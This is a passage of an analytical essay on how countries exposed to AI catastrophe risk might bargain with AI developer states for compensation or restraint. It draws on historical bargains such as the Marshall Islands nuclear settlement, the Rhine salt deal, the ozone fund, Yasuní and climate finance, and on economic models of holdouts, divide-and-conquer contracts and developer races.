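Americans harmed by their own country's nuclear programme did better than the Marshallese. Their compensation scheme has paid out nearly $2.9 billion, according to IPPNW (2026), a federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons. *The Enduring Nuclear Legacy in the Marshall Islands* (Firth, 2024) reports that the Marshall Islands asked for compensation comparable to what victims of the Nevada tests received. The two groups are not identical, since the American scheme also covers uranium workers, but its beneficiaries,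 unlike the Marshallese, could vote for members of Congress.

The islands gained some leverage when the Compact came up for renewal in 2023, because the United States was competing with China in the Pacific and wanted to keep exclusive military access to a large part of it. The United States agreed to provide $2.3 billion over 20 years, an amount that matches the tribunal's awards only by coincidence. The package includes a $700 million trust fund that the Marshallese government says it will use for people affected by the tests.

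The United States still insisted that the 1986 settlement stood, although the Marshall Islands claims about $3 billion in unpaid damages. The Marshallese foreign minister said that the negotiators had won "substantial increases" in funding but could not resolve the nuclear legacy (Rostampour, 2023, *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands*). The Marshallese chief negotiator told the Marianas Business Journal that friends in Congress had urged the islands to "take what you have".

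In October 2026 the Marshallese delegation asked the UN Human Rights Council how it could get justice from a country that considers the matter settled. Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026) reports that the United States, which had left the Council the year before, did not take part.

The United States kept its promise in the narrow sense that it paid the $150 million. If the islanders had any real choice, their mistake was to give up all future claims for a fixed sum before anyone had worked out the damage. An AI developer likewise knows more about its systems than an exposed country does, which is another reason to limit any waiver to named risks. If a tribunal will later decide what the country is owed, the waiver should lapse whenever the fund cannot pay the tribunal's awards.

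The Marshallese government also enforced the bargain against its own people. Landowners on Kwajalein Atoll, where the United States tests missile defences, occupied their land in 1982 to protest against a new lease. Gaviria Betancur reports that the United States withheld the rent and cut off food, water and banking services to the atoll. The Compact made the Marshallese government responsible for providing the land, and in 1986 the government requisitioned it and removed the remaining protesters. A government that promised a developer land and electricity for data centres could also have to enforce the deal against its own people.

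### Salt in the Rhine

Countries harmed by pollution in the Rhine helped to pay the polluter. In the early 1970s, a French state-owned company in Alsace was dumping waste salt from its potash mines into the river, accounting for 30–40% of the river's salt load. The salt damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands, the last country on the river. The Dutch could not retaliate in kind because nothing they put into the Rhine would reach France.

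In 1972 the governments of France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands agreed to compensate the French company for the profits it would lose by dumping less salt. Deryugina and colleagues report that France paid 30% and the Netherlands 34%. Germany and Switzerland covered the rest. Their own companies also dumped salt, and the two governments preferred paying the French company to making their own companies cut back.

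The four countries and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1976, but people in Alsace opposed the plan to inject the salt underground, and the French government put off ratifying the treaty. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador in protest. The treaty came into force only in 1985, 13 years after the first agreement.

In 1991 the governments revised the deal and moved a quarter of the money from cutting pollution in France to purifying water in the Netherlands, which had become cheaper. Subtracting that quarter from the Dutch share of 34% leaves the Netherlands paying 9% of the cost and the polluting countries paying 91%.

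The bargain survived because it involved few governments, all of which had other business with one another, and because anyone could measure the salt. Even so, the Netherlands, the main victim, initially paid the largest share that Deryugina and colleagues report for any one country. Exposed countries that want slower or safer AI could also be asked to pay a large share of the cost.

The 1991 change is also relevant to AI. A developer state could pay for cheap measures that an exposed country can use to protect itself, such as detecting new diseases early.

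### When such bargains succeed

Deryugina and colleagues found that real bargains over environmental harm work when rights are clear, contracts are enforceable and bargaining is fairly cheap. In laboratory experiments, people often reach the efficient outcome. In a 1982 experiment, groups chose it in 89.5% of 114 decisions when one person held the right to decide and everyone knew what each outcome was worth. Groups did much worse when two people shared the right or the participants lacked information.

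Outside the laboratory, polluters rarely pay unless a court might force them to. In 2002 an American power company bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, for well above their market value after residents complained about pollution from its coal plant. Nobody had sued, but the town's lawyers had threatened to. Deryugina and colleagues found that in all but one of their polluter-pays cases, the polluter seemed to be paying to avoid a court order. An exposed country has no such legal threat to make against a developer state.

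When pollution crosses borders, the victims often pay to reduce it, rather than the polluters. Japan, worried about sulphur blowing over from China, spent more than $500 million on cleaner coal and energy efficiency in seven Asian countries. Chinese power plants outside the programme did not install sulphur filters, which suggests that those in the programme installed them because Japan paid. Sweden and Finland have paid to reduce pollution of the Baltic Sea by Russia, Estonia and other countries.

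These arrangements can also fail. Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to get Russian smelters near its border to emit less sulphur, and achieved nothing. Russia was in chaos after the Soviet collapse, and contracts there were hard to enforce.

In most of the larger successes, one body, such as a government or a conservation charity, acted for many people. The survey can't show how often bargaining works in general, because nobody keeps a register of attempts and failures may go unreported. It also counts any voluntary deal as an improvement for both sides. That is reasonable for the farmers whom the water company Vittel paid to use less fertiliser, but harder to justify for the Marshall Islands' settlement.

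### Paying to protect the ozone layer

The most successful of the five bargains began in 1990. Three years earlier, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs until then, but hundreds of millions of people in China and India were about to buy their first refrigerators, which could have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. Both countries refused to join without financial help.

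Rich countries responded by creating the Multilateral Fund. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined, and both soon did. Since then donors have contributed roughly $5 billion, more than 90% of what they agreed to pay. They agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the largest amount yet for a three-year period.

The fund pays the "incremental cost" of giving up the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million on new equipment that will save it $300,000 in running costs, the incremental cost is $700,000. The fund has never compensated anyone for skin cancer or the risk of it.

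Several rules helped to keep both sides honest:

- Each donor's share follows the UN's scale for dividing its own budget, so everyone can see which countries have not paid.
- Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on the committee that runs the fund. If the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of both groups.
- The treaty acknowledges that poor countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the money. A country that doesn't get enough help can report this, and the other members may not start proceedings against it while they decide what to do.
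- Larger projects receive money in instalments. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, with each yearly payment depending on audited cuts. China finished in 2007, more than two years early.
- Members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stay outside the treaty.

Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen since about 2012, and researchers later used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

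Donors paid partly because the protocol benefited them greatly, not only because of the rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. With so much to gain, donors might have paid reliably even under weaker rules.

The fund paid China and India because they could make the danger worse. A country that could host a reckless developer's data centres might be able to demand money in the same way, but Malawi could not. The fund's rules are worth copying in any deal on AI, but its record gives little evidence about whether a developer would pay a country that can only suffer the harm.

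### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if the rest of the world paid $3.6 billion over 13 years. That was about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Burning it would have released some 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and drilling would have threatened the forest and the isolated peoples who live there.

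Ecuador tried to make the offer credible. The UN's development agency managed the money, and larger donors received certificates that promised a refund if Ecuador ever drilled. But the refund would have come without interest, from a government that had defaulted on some of its foreign debt in 2008. Correa also kept an alternative plan to drill, which gave donors a reason to doubt the promise.

By August 2013 the fund had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target. Correa cancelled the offer, saying that the world had failed Ecuador, and production began in 2016.

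The benefits of leaving the oil in the ground would have gone to everyone, so each government could hope that others would pay. Germany had seemed the most likely large donor, but its development minister refused to contribute, partly for fear that other oil producers would ask for the same. Unlike the ozone fund, Ecuador's trust fund also didn't assign governments shares of the cost, so no government broke a promise by giving nothing.

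In 2023, about 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to end drilling in that part of the park, without any payment from abroad. The government was slow to obey. It said closing the field would take until 2029, and two years after the vote it had shut only a small fraction of the wells.

A group of exposed countries that tried to pay an AI developer for restraint could fail in the same way as Yasuní's donors. They could guard against this by making each contribution conditional on the others, so that nobody pays until the pledges reach an agreed total. Ecuador had set a minimum of $100 million for the fund's early stage, but that was less than 3% of the full price. The referendum also suggests that a promise of restraint may be safer when the developer's own voters support it, although Ecuador's voters have struggled to get their government to act.

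### The $100 billion climate pledge

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to "mobilise" $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. The money could come from public or private sources, and the rich countries did not specify how much each of them owed or what would count toward the total.

The OECD put the total at $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. It reached $115.9 billion in 2022, passing the target two years late. The shortfall over the two missed years was about $27 billion, and no country was responsible for making it up.

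The charity Oxfam thinks even these figures are far too high, and put the real value of the money provided in 2020 at between $21 billion and $24.5 billion. Most of the difference comes from loans, which make up about 70% of the public money and which the OECD counts at face value. If a country borrows $100 million for ten years at 2% interest when it would otherwise have paid 6%, the loan saves it about $29 million in today's money, but the lender can report the full $100 million.

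Governments also decided for themselves what counted as climate finance. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan had included loans of about $2.4 billion for a coal-fired power station at Matarbari, in Bangladesh. The pledge did not set each country's share, so it was easy to pay too little. The United States provided less than $8 billion in 2020, while the news site Carbon Brief calculated that it should have provided about $40 billion, based on its share of rich countries' past emissions.

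In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in unpaid American pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for helping developing countries deal with climate change. The countries it supports had no way to collect the money.

Rich countries have avoided calling climate finance compensation. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage from climate change gives no basis for "any liability or compensation". In 2024 they set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and again did not specify how much each country would pay.

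The OECD and Oxfam measure different things, and both measurements are useful. A cheap loan for a solar farm can do a lot of good even if the lender gets its money back. But a payment for bearing a risk has to leave the recipient better off by the promised amount, so Oxfam's approach is the right one for measuring such payments. If a developer state promised Bangladesh the $13 billion a year it would need to accept a 1% risk, and delivered it the way rich countries delivered climate finance in 2020, the real value would be about $3 billion a year.

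### Sums and delivery compared

| Bargain | Who bore the danger | Who paid | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | Islanders | United States | $150 million for all claims | In full, but the awards came to over $2.3 billion |
| Rhine salt | Mainly Dutch farmers and water users | France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands | The polluter's lost profits | Yes, after a 13-year delay |
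| Ozone fund | Everyone | Rich countries | $240 million at first, roughly $5 billion since | Over 90% |
| Yasuní | Everyone, and people in the forest | Foreign donors | $3.6 billion, requested by Ecuador | $13.3 million |
| Climate finance | Everyone, poor countries most | Rich countries | $100 billion a year by 2020 | $83 billion in 2020, worth under $25 billion by Oxfam's count |

Payments arrived most reliably when the payer got something it wanted for itself. Donors to the ozone fund were protecting their own citizens from skin cancer, and the United States paid the Marshall Islands more once it was competing with China for influence in the Pacific. The weakest case was Yasuní, where each donor's own share of the benefit was tiny. None of the five bargains fully compensated people for the danger they bore.

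These sums are all small compared with the bill for AI risk. Everything donors have paid into the ozone fund since 1991 would cover Bangladesh's $13 billion a year for less than five months. Paying everyone outside the two developer states would cost $1.6 trillion a year, which is 16 times the climate pledge and more than five times the new climate goal for 2035. An adviser should treat even a sincere offer to pay the whole world's bill as very unlikely to be kept.

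A deal with a few countries would be closer in size to payments that governments have made before. The adviser can improve the odds by insisting on terms that the climate pledge lacked: a fixed amount from each payer, grants instead of loans, and a baseline that excludes existing aid from the total. China's factory closures are evidence that payment in instalments can work.

### How AI differs from these cases

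In all five cases, the victims could expect to live and press their claims. Climate change comes closest to ending a recipient country, because the Marshall Islands are on average only two metres above the sea, which in the worst case could rise by that much by 2100. Even then, the Marshallese would survive somewhere and could keep pressing their claims, as they have for decades over the nuclear tests. The past cases are therefore evidence about whether governments pay what they promise when the recipients are still alive, but not about how to compensate people for extinction.

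The payers also continued to need something from the recipients. France needed Dutch cooperation in Europe, and donors to the ozone fund needed China to keep its factories closed. The United States was always far stronger than the Marshall Islands, but it still wanted its missile range on Kwajalein. None of these payers stood to gain decisive power over the recipient from the activity it was paying for. If AI gives a developer state that much power before its payments fall due, even the disappointing record of climate finance may be too optimistic a guide.

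The earlier bargains also covered things that were easier to measure than AI risk. Inspectors could measure the salt in the Rhine and detect banned chemicals in the air, and anyone could see whether Ecuador was drilling. Tran notes that insurance works best for harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses. A fund modelled on the ozone fund could pay for things an inspector can check, such as a closed data centre or a completed safety test, but not yet for each percentage point of reduced risk.

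## Bargaining when there are many countries and several developers

No single body negotiates for everyone exposed to AI risk. The UN has 191 members besides the United States and China, and each can join a deal, refuse it, or wait to see what the others get. Their separate choices can prevent a good deal or allow a bad one.

### Why countries stay away from the table

Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that the theorem leaves out a choice made before bargaining. If agreements are voluntary, each party first decides alone whether to take part, and only those who join then bargain.

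Suppose a developer would adopt a safety measure in return for a payment of 65, and the measure is worth 10 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 35 by paying for it. But the measure also protects countries that don't pay, and any seven that met would buy it without the rest, since it is worth 70 to them. Each of the seven would pay about 9.3 and gain about 0.7, while the other three would gain 10 each, so every government would rather be one of the three.

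Exactly seven countries might attend, in which case the measure goes ahead. But if the governments can't agree on which seven, each may decide at random whether to attend. Attending is then as good for a country as staying away only if each country attends with a probability of about 16%. At that probability, the chance that at least seven attend is about 1 in 4,000.

Suppose that sending a delegation costs 1. Even a country whose presence is decisive gains only 0.7 by attending, which is less than the cost, so every country does better to stay at home whatever the others do, and the deal fails. Dixit and Olson reach the same conclusion in their own model, where outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small costs of taking part rule out the efficient one.

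*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports an experiment in which groups fell short of efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially when the groups were larger. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help.

The number of parties matters in theory too. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two parties who can contract freely always reach an efficient outcome. When there are three or more parties and participation is voluntary, in some situations every outcome their model allows is inefficient, because some parties stay out to benefit from the others' agreement.

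A country may also stay out because it expects to buy access later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they share the good cable, each gains 8. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other buys the poor cable. The family that refused then pays 10 for access and gains 10, while the family that bought the cable gains only 5.

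This example has only two parties, and it works only if a family that stays away can't make its own offer, an assumption Ellingsen and Paltseva call debatable. Still, a government might be tempted not to help fund a system for detecting engineered diseases, expecting its neighbours to build a cheaper one and sell it access.

### One project and three countries

Free riding spoils deals in which exposed countries pay for safety. When a developer instead wants to buy these countries' consent, the result depends on how many of them must refuse to stop the project.

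Suppose a project would be worth 20 to the developer and cost three countries 10 each. It should not go ahead, and if each country has a veto it won't, because the developer can't afford to pay them 30.

If the developer's gain is 40, there is a surplus of 10 to share and everyone could be better off. But if two countries settle for 10, the third can demand up to 20 and take the whole surplus. If all three demand 20, they will get nothing, because the total of 60 is more than the developer gains.

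Signing countries one at a time can make this worse. Suppose payments are not refundable, and each country splits equally with the developer whatever gain remains when its turn comes. Once two countries have signed, the last signature is worth 40 to the developer and costs the country 10. They split the difference of 30, so the country receives 25 and the developer keeps 15. The second signature is therefore worth only 15 to the developer, and the same split gives the second country 12.5 and leaves the developer 2.5. The first signature is then worth only 2.5 to the developer but costs the first country 10, so the developer never starts the project, even though paying each country 11 would have left everyone better off.

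More vetoes make agreement harder. If each of the 191 countries held out for 1% of the surplus, their demands would add up to almost twice the surplus.

Countries also have a reason to exaggerate their losses, since nobody else can see how large those losses are. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) shows that this kind of private information rules out fully efficient bargaining in many settings, however the negotiation is designed. With two parties, one good remedy is a liability rule that sets the payment at the victim's expected loss. With more than two, Segal and Whinston find that the rules must also limit each party's power to hold out.

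Now suppose that no country can stop the project alone, but any two can, for instance by cutting off supplies together. The developer again gains 20 and the three countries lose 10 each, so the project does more harm than good. The developer offers each country 0.1 for its consent. A country that expects the other two to sign will lose 10 whether or not it signs, so it takes the 0.1. If all three reason this way, the developer pays 0.3 in total and the countries lose 30. Two countries that trusted each other to refuse would both refuse, so the outcome depends on what the countries expect of one another.

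The developer does not have to rely on those expectations. It can make public, take-it-or-leave-it offers to one country at a time. If the first country refused, the developer would need both of the others and would have to pay each more than 10, for a total above what the project is worth. The first country can therefore stop the project, so the developer has to pay it 10.1. The second country cannot stop it, because if it refuses, the developer will pay the third country 10.1 and still make a profit. The second country therefore signs for 0.1. The developer spends 10.2 in total to impose losses of 30, and the third country gets nothing.

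| Developer's gain | Who can stop the project | How the developer makes its offers | What it pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Any one country | Either way | Nothing, as it would need 30 | The harmful project stops |
| 40 | Any one country | One at a time, splitting what remains | Nothing, as it never starts | A worthwhile project fails |
| 20 | Any two together | All at once | 0.3, if each expects the others to sign | The harmful project goes ahead |
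| 20 | Any two together | One at a time | 10.2 | The harmful project goes ahead |

Few countries have anything like a veto over frontier AI, so most of them face the danger described in the last two rows of the table. Holdouts are a problem mainly for a developer that depends on a few suppliers it can't replace.

### Contracts that divide and conquer

Economists first worked out this kind of deal for monopolies. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, consider a firm that asks its 100 customers to promise not to buy from a rival. If 90 sign, the rival can't sell enough to enter the market. Each customer then loses 14 from higher prices, and the firm gains 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the firm would gain, so the scheme looks unprofitable.

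But suppose the firm has already signed 70 customers for 980, which it can't get back. It would then pay another 20 customers 14 each, or 280, to secure a further 300 from the 30 who remain. The next ten customers can see that if they refuse, the firm will pay the last 20 instead, so they sign for nothing. Once it is clear that one customer's refusal won't stop the scheme, even the first 70 have no reason to demand payment.

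Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, built a general theory of one party making deals with many others. When the deals hurt those who don't sign, the party making the offers tends to make too many deals, because those who would fare worse by refusing will accept less to sign. Consent to risky AI fits this description if each signature makes the project more likely to go ahead. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, extends the theory to public "bads", or harms that fall on everyone. The developer's best strategy in that case is to rank the countries and offer the first enough that it would accept whatever the rest do. The developer then offers the second just enough to accept given that the first has, and so on down the list.

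Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to two critics, stress that such contracts are normally unprofitable and work only under "certain limited conditions". The developer must also be able to refuse to bargain over its offer. Otherwise, a country that knows its signature is crucial may demand most of the developer's profit.

Experiments suggest that exclusion depends on whether buyers can talk to each other and how the seller makes its offers. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had people play buyers and sellers in this game. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When buyers could talk but the seller could make them different offers, it bought off some at the expense of others, and exclusion became more likely. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers who approached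 buyers one after another succeeded significantly more often than those who approached them all at once.

Governments talk to one another constantly, so a developer could not easily keep them apart and buy everyone's consent for 0.1. It could still offer countries different terms, so an adviser should find out what other countries have been offered before replying. The adviser should also be suspicious of short deadlines, which Rasmusen and colleagues describe as a way to keep customers from conferring.

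Secrecy can work against the developer. In the example, the second country gave in because it could see that the first had signed. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) shows that buying off some buyers to weaken the rest fails if buyers can't see one another's offers, provided that a buyer who gets a surprising offer doesn't assume that the others' offers have also changed in the firm's favour. So a developer has good reason to publicise its first few agreements.

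### When a second developer is racing

A country that accepts American money still bears whatever risk China's companies create. If the United States and China each imposed a separate 1% risk, the country would face a risk of almost 2% and would need payment from both.

It may be hard to say how much of the risk each developer causes. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever wins will release a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If either dropped out, the other would win and the risk would stay at 10%, so if each paid only for the risk it added, neither would owe anything. Exposed countries should therefore set a price for the race as a whole and divide it between the developers.

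A country that consents to one developer's plans can speed up that developer's rival too. For example, Bangladesh might host data centres that let an American company move faster, raising the company's risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%. A Chinese rival might then cut its own testing to keep up, which would add another half a percentage point. At the middle estimate, Bangladesh would have charged about $245 billion for the first half point, when the full point of extra risk called for $490 billion. To avoid undercharging, it should include the rival's likely reaction in its price.

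Competition between developers raises the price only of things that one developer can keep from the other, such as exclusive use of a power supply. A country's silence about AI risk in general benefits both developers, so each would prefer that the other pay for it.

More developers can also make restraint harder. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies job losses rather than catastrophe, but the incentive is similar. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, while the resulting loss of customer spending hurts every firm in the market. With two firms, each bears half of the damage it does, and with ten firms, each bears a tenth. A voluntary agreement to hold back would fail because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. In their model, only a tax on automation fully solves the problem.

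### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow the race

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's firms ignore most of the damage because it falls on others. Developers may ignore a catastrophe even if it would hurt them as much as anyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers that must decide when to release a very powerful AI system. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the loss to each developer if it isn't, and I the cost of releasing it. S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The expected payoffs are:

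first to release: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Being first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is.

Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each developer 1,000, releasing the system costs 10, and the developer that comes second gets no prize. Each developer would rather be first if the prize is worth more than about 11, but releasing the system has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 122. Tan calls the range between these numbers the "suicide region". If the prize is 50, the first developer can expect to lose 65 and the second to lose 100, so each rushes to be first. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe widens the region to between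 11 and 233 and doesn't discourage them.

Four assumptions drive the result:

- The race is already under way, so a developer that waits expects its rival to go ahead.
- The winner takes nearly everything.
- A catastrophe costs both developers the same.
- The chance of catastrophe is the same whoever releases the system.

The first assumption matters most. With a prize of 50, both developers would get 0 if neither released the system, which is better than losing 65. If each were sure that the other would wait, both would wait. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which developers decide whether to start a race. In that model, a large enough danger does make mutual restraint stable. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that reliable inspections could do more to restrain developers than warnings about the size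 of the disaster. Tan agrees that inspections would calm the early part of a race, but expects a sprint once a developer learns that its rival is close to finishing.

Changing the last assumption can help or hurt. If the rival would take more time and make its system 95% safe, a developer that waited would expect to lose 50 instead of 100. With a prize of 50, it would rather wait than go first and lose 65. But suppose a developer thinks its own system is 90% safe and its rival's only 85%. It would release its system even if the prize were worth nothing, to keep the rival from going first. If both developers believe this about each other, they have more reason to hurry the worse they think a catastrophe would be.

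Tan's model does not include exposed countries, but we can add payments to them. A payment that both developers owe no matter which one wins cancels out, as the catastrophe does, so it compensates people without slowing the race. A fee of 200 on whichever developer releases its system first would raise the lowest prize worth racing for from 11 to 233, which is also the prize at which a release starts to benefit the two developers combined. But if only the United States owed the fee, it would hold back while China raced for any prize above 11.

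Tan proposes two remedies. In the first, a developer would deposit money and lose it if it released a system without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice one developer's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could afford. In the second, the developers would share the prize through a windfall clause. In the example, promising the loser about 48% of the prize would raise the lowest prize worth racing for to 233.

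If the same 48% went to exposed countries and the losing developer got nothing, the figure would rise only from 11 to 21, and reaching 233 would take about 95% of the prize. Sharing with the rival works better because developers then have less to fear from losing. The windfall clause that would slow the race most is therefore different from the one that would help Bangladesh most.

### What countries can do together

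The simplest remedy is for exposed countries to negotiate as a bloc, perhaps through a regional organisation. In the three-country example, a bloc would demand at least 30, so the project, which is worth only 20, would not go ahead. If the project were worth 40, the bloc and the developer could split the surplus of 10 equally by agreeing on a payment of 35. Paltseva and Ellingsen's work supports a strong form of this, in which countries own the relevant assets jointly so that no member can act alone. For example, a regional body might issue all licences for large data centres.

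A bloc needs a way to keep its members from signing separately. In the example, a penalty of 5 on any country that did would be just enough, because the developer would have to pay the first country to sign 15 and the second 5, which would use up its whole gain of 20. Few regional organisations could impose a penalty half as large as the harm. The members would also have to agree on how to divide the money, which is hard when one of them hosts data centres and another has no reliable electricity.

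Countries that can't form a bloc could agree on a minimum price. A minimum just above 10 would stop the harmful project in the example, because two signatures would cost more than 20. The minimum could be a multiple of national income for each percentage point of risk, so that it scales with what each country stands to lose.

Experiments offer some support for setting a common minimum. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found large gains when each member of a group could propose a minimum contribution and everyone had to give at least the lowest amount proposed. Asking members to give less did not lead more of them to join. However, if a developer had won over even one government, that government could propose a price near zero and so lower the minimum for every country. A country could also secretly undercut the minimum by accepting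 the full price and then overpaying the developer for chips.

A most-favoured-nation clause would entitle every country that signs to the best terms the developer gives any of them. The developer could not pay the first country 10.1 and the second 0.1, because it would owe both 10.1. The clause would also weaken holdouts. A developer that would gain 40 from a deal with three countries could refuse the last one's demand for 25, because it would have to pay all three the same amount, or 75 in total.

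Such a clause allows the developer to offer every country 0.1, so it works only if the countries also confer and refuse together, as Landeo and Spier's buyers did. The clause must also define equal terms, since an equal sum per country and an equal sum per person favour different countries. Inspectors would have to see all of each deal, including any military help.

A treaty can also be written to take effect only once enough countries have joined. If nobody paid for the safety measure until all ten countries had signed, each would pay 6.5 for something worth 10. None could get it free by staying away, so each would have a reason to attend even if attending cost 1. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) studies groups that set such a requirement before anyone decides whether to join.

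Requiring every country to join gives each of them a veto, which brings back the holdout problem. It also makes the agreement fragile. If each of 191 governments had a 1% chance of failing to ratify because of an election or a crisis, the chance of all of them ratifying would be only 15%. Requiring only 170 would make success almost certain if all 191 tried to join, but then no single country's signature would be likely to matter, and many would stay out. Segal proves a version of this for large groups, where even a little random failure means that hardly anyone's decision is crucial.

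An AI treaty may work better if it takes effect based on what its members control rather than on how many governments have joined. The Paris Agreement took effect once 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions had joined. An AI treaty could require members that together supply most of the world's advanced chips and chipmaking machines, a group small enough for each signature to matter. These suppliers could charge American and Chinese developers the same fee for releasing a risky system. Collecting it from China would be harder, because Chinese companies are trying to do without foreign chips. Malawi, which has no chips to withhold, could offer the suppliers its vote in the UN General Assembly, which counts as much as Japan's, in return for a fixed share of the fee.

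## Deciding between payment for acquiescence and payment for restraint

Whether exposed countries bargain alone or as a bloc, they have to decide whether to ask for compensation or safer AI. A developer state willing to spend $10 billion could use it for either. Compensation doesn't reduce the risk, and the developer has to pay each country separately because a dollar paid to Bangladesh does nothing for Nepal. Safer AI protects both countries and everyone else.

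### When safety spending is worth more than cash

Jones derives a rule for how much to spend on reducing the risk. For modest sums it comes to this:

best spending, as a share of income = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and an American life is valued at 180 years of consumption, multiplying the three gives spending of 1.8% of income.

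The idea behind the rule is to keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. The same idea lets us compare safety spending with compensation. Risk times value of life is the bill, so:

worth of an extra dollar spent on safety = effectiveness × bill ÷ amount already spent

Compensating everyone outside the United States and China for a 1% risk of AI catastrophe would cost about $63 trillion. Suppose developers have already committed $100 billion to safety and a developer state offers $10 billion more.

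| | Effectiveness of 0.01 | Effectiveness of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after the extra spending | 0.999% | 0.9999% |
| Worth of that cut to exposed countries | $63 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Worth of the same money as cash | $10 billion | $10 billion |

In the middle column, safety spending is worth six times as much as cash, even though it barely reduces the risk. In the right-hand column, safety spending achieves so little that the countries should take the cash, which comes to about $1.60 a person. The two options are worth the same when effectiveness is about 0.0016.

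Nobody has measured how effective spending on AI safety is. Jones offers 0.01 as a plausible minimum but does not estimate it from data. The true figure could be much lower if researchers don't know how to make powerful AI safe, or if a developer spends the new money on safety work it would have paid for anyway.

Jones also builds a fuller model, in which Americans would do best to spend 15.8% of national income on AI safety every year for ten years. An adviser shouldn't quote that figure, because the spending would cost more than its benefits are worth, even at Jones's own value of life. Ten years of it would cost about 1.6 years' income, and in the model it cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about 0.6 years' income. The model seems to compare the value of the lives saved with one year's spending instead of ten. For the same reason, the 1.8% is better read as a total than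 as a yearly amount. Even without this correction, the best policy in a third of Jones's simulations was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

A single country's interest can differ from the group's. With an effectiveness of 0.01, the extra $10 billion of safety spending is worth about $490 million to Bangladesh. If the developer offered Bangladesh the whole $10 billion in cash, the cash would be worth about 20 times as much to it, but the exposed countries together would be $53 billion worse off than with the safety spending. If the developer divided the cash among all the exposed countries in proportion to their bills, Bangladesh would get only $78 million and should prefer safety. It therefore makes sense for a country to ask for cash when it negotiates alone and for safety when it negotiates as part of a large group.

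### What an ideal bargain would do

Under the Coase theorem's conditions, the parties would not have to choose between the two payments. They would cut the risk until a further cut cost more than it saved. If people had a right to safety, the developer would then compensate them for the remaining risk. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and the developer could reduce it in three steps.

| Cut in the risk | Cost to the developer | Worth to exposed countries |
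|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.5% | $2 trillion | $31.5 trillion |
| From 0.5% to 0.3% | $8 trillion | $12.6 trillion |
| From 0.3% to 0.2% | $10 trillion | $6.3 trillion |

The developer would take the first two steps and stop. It would owe $18.9 trillion for the remaining 0.3% risk, for a total cost of $28.9 trillion, compared with $63 trillion if it paid compensation without reducing the risk. If exposed countries had no right to safety, they would have to pay the developer at least $10 trillion for the same two cuts and would get nothing for the risk that remained. The example leaves out the benefit of lower risk to the developer's own people, which would justify cutting the risk further.

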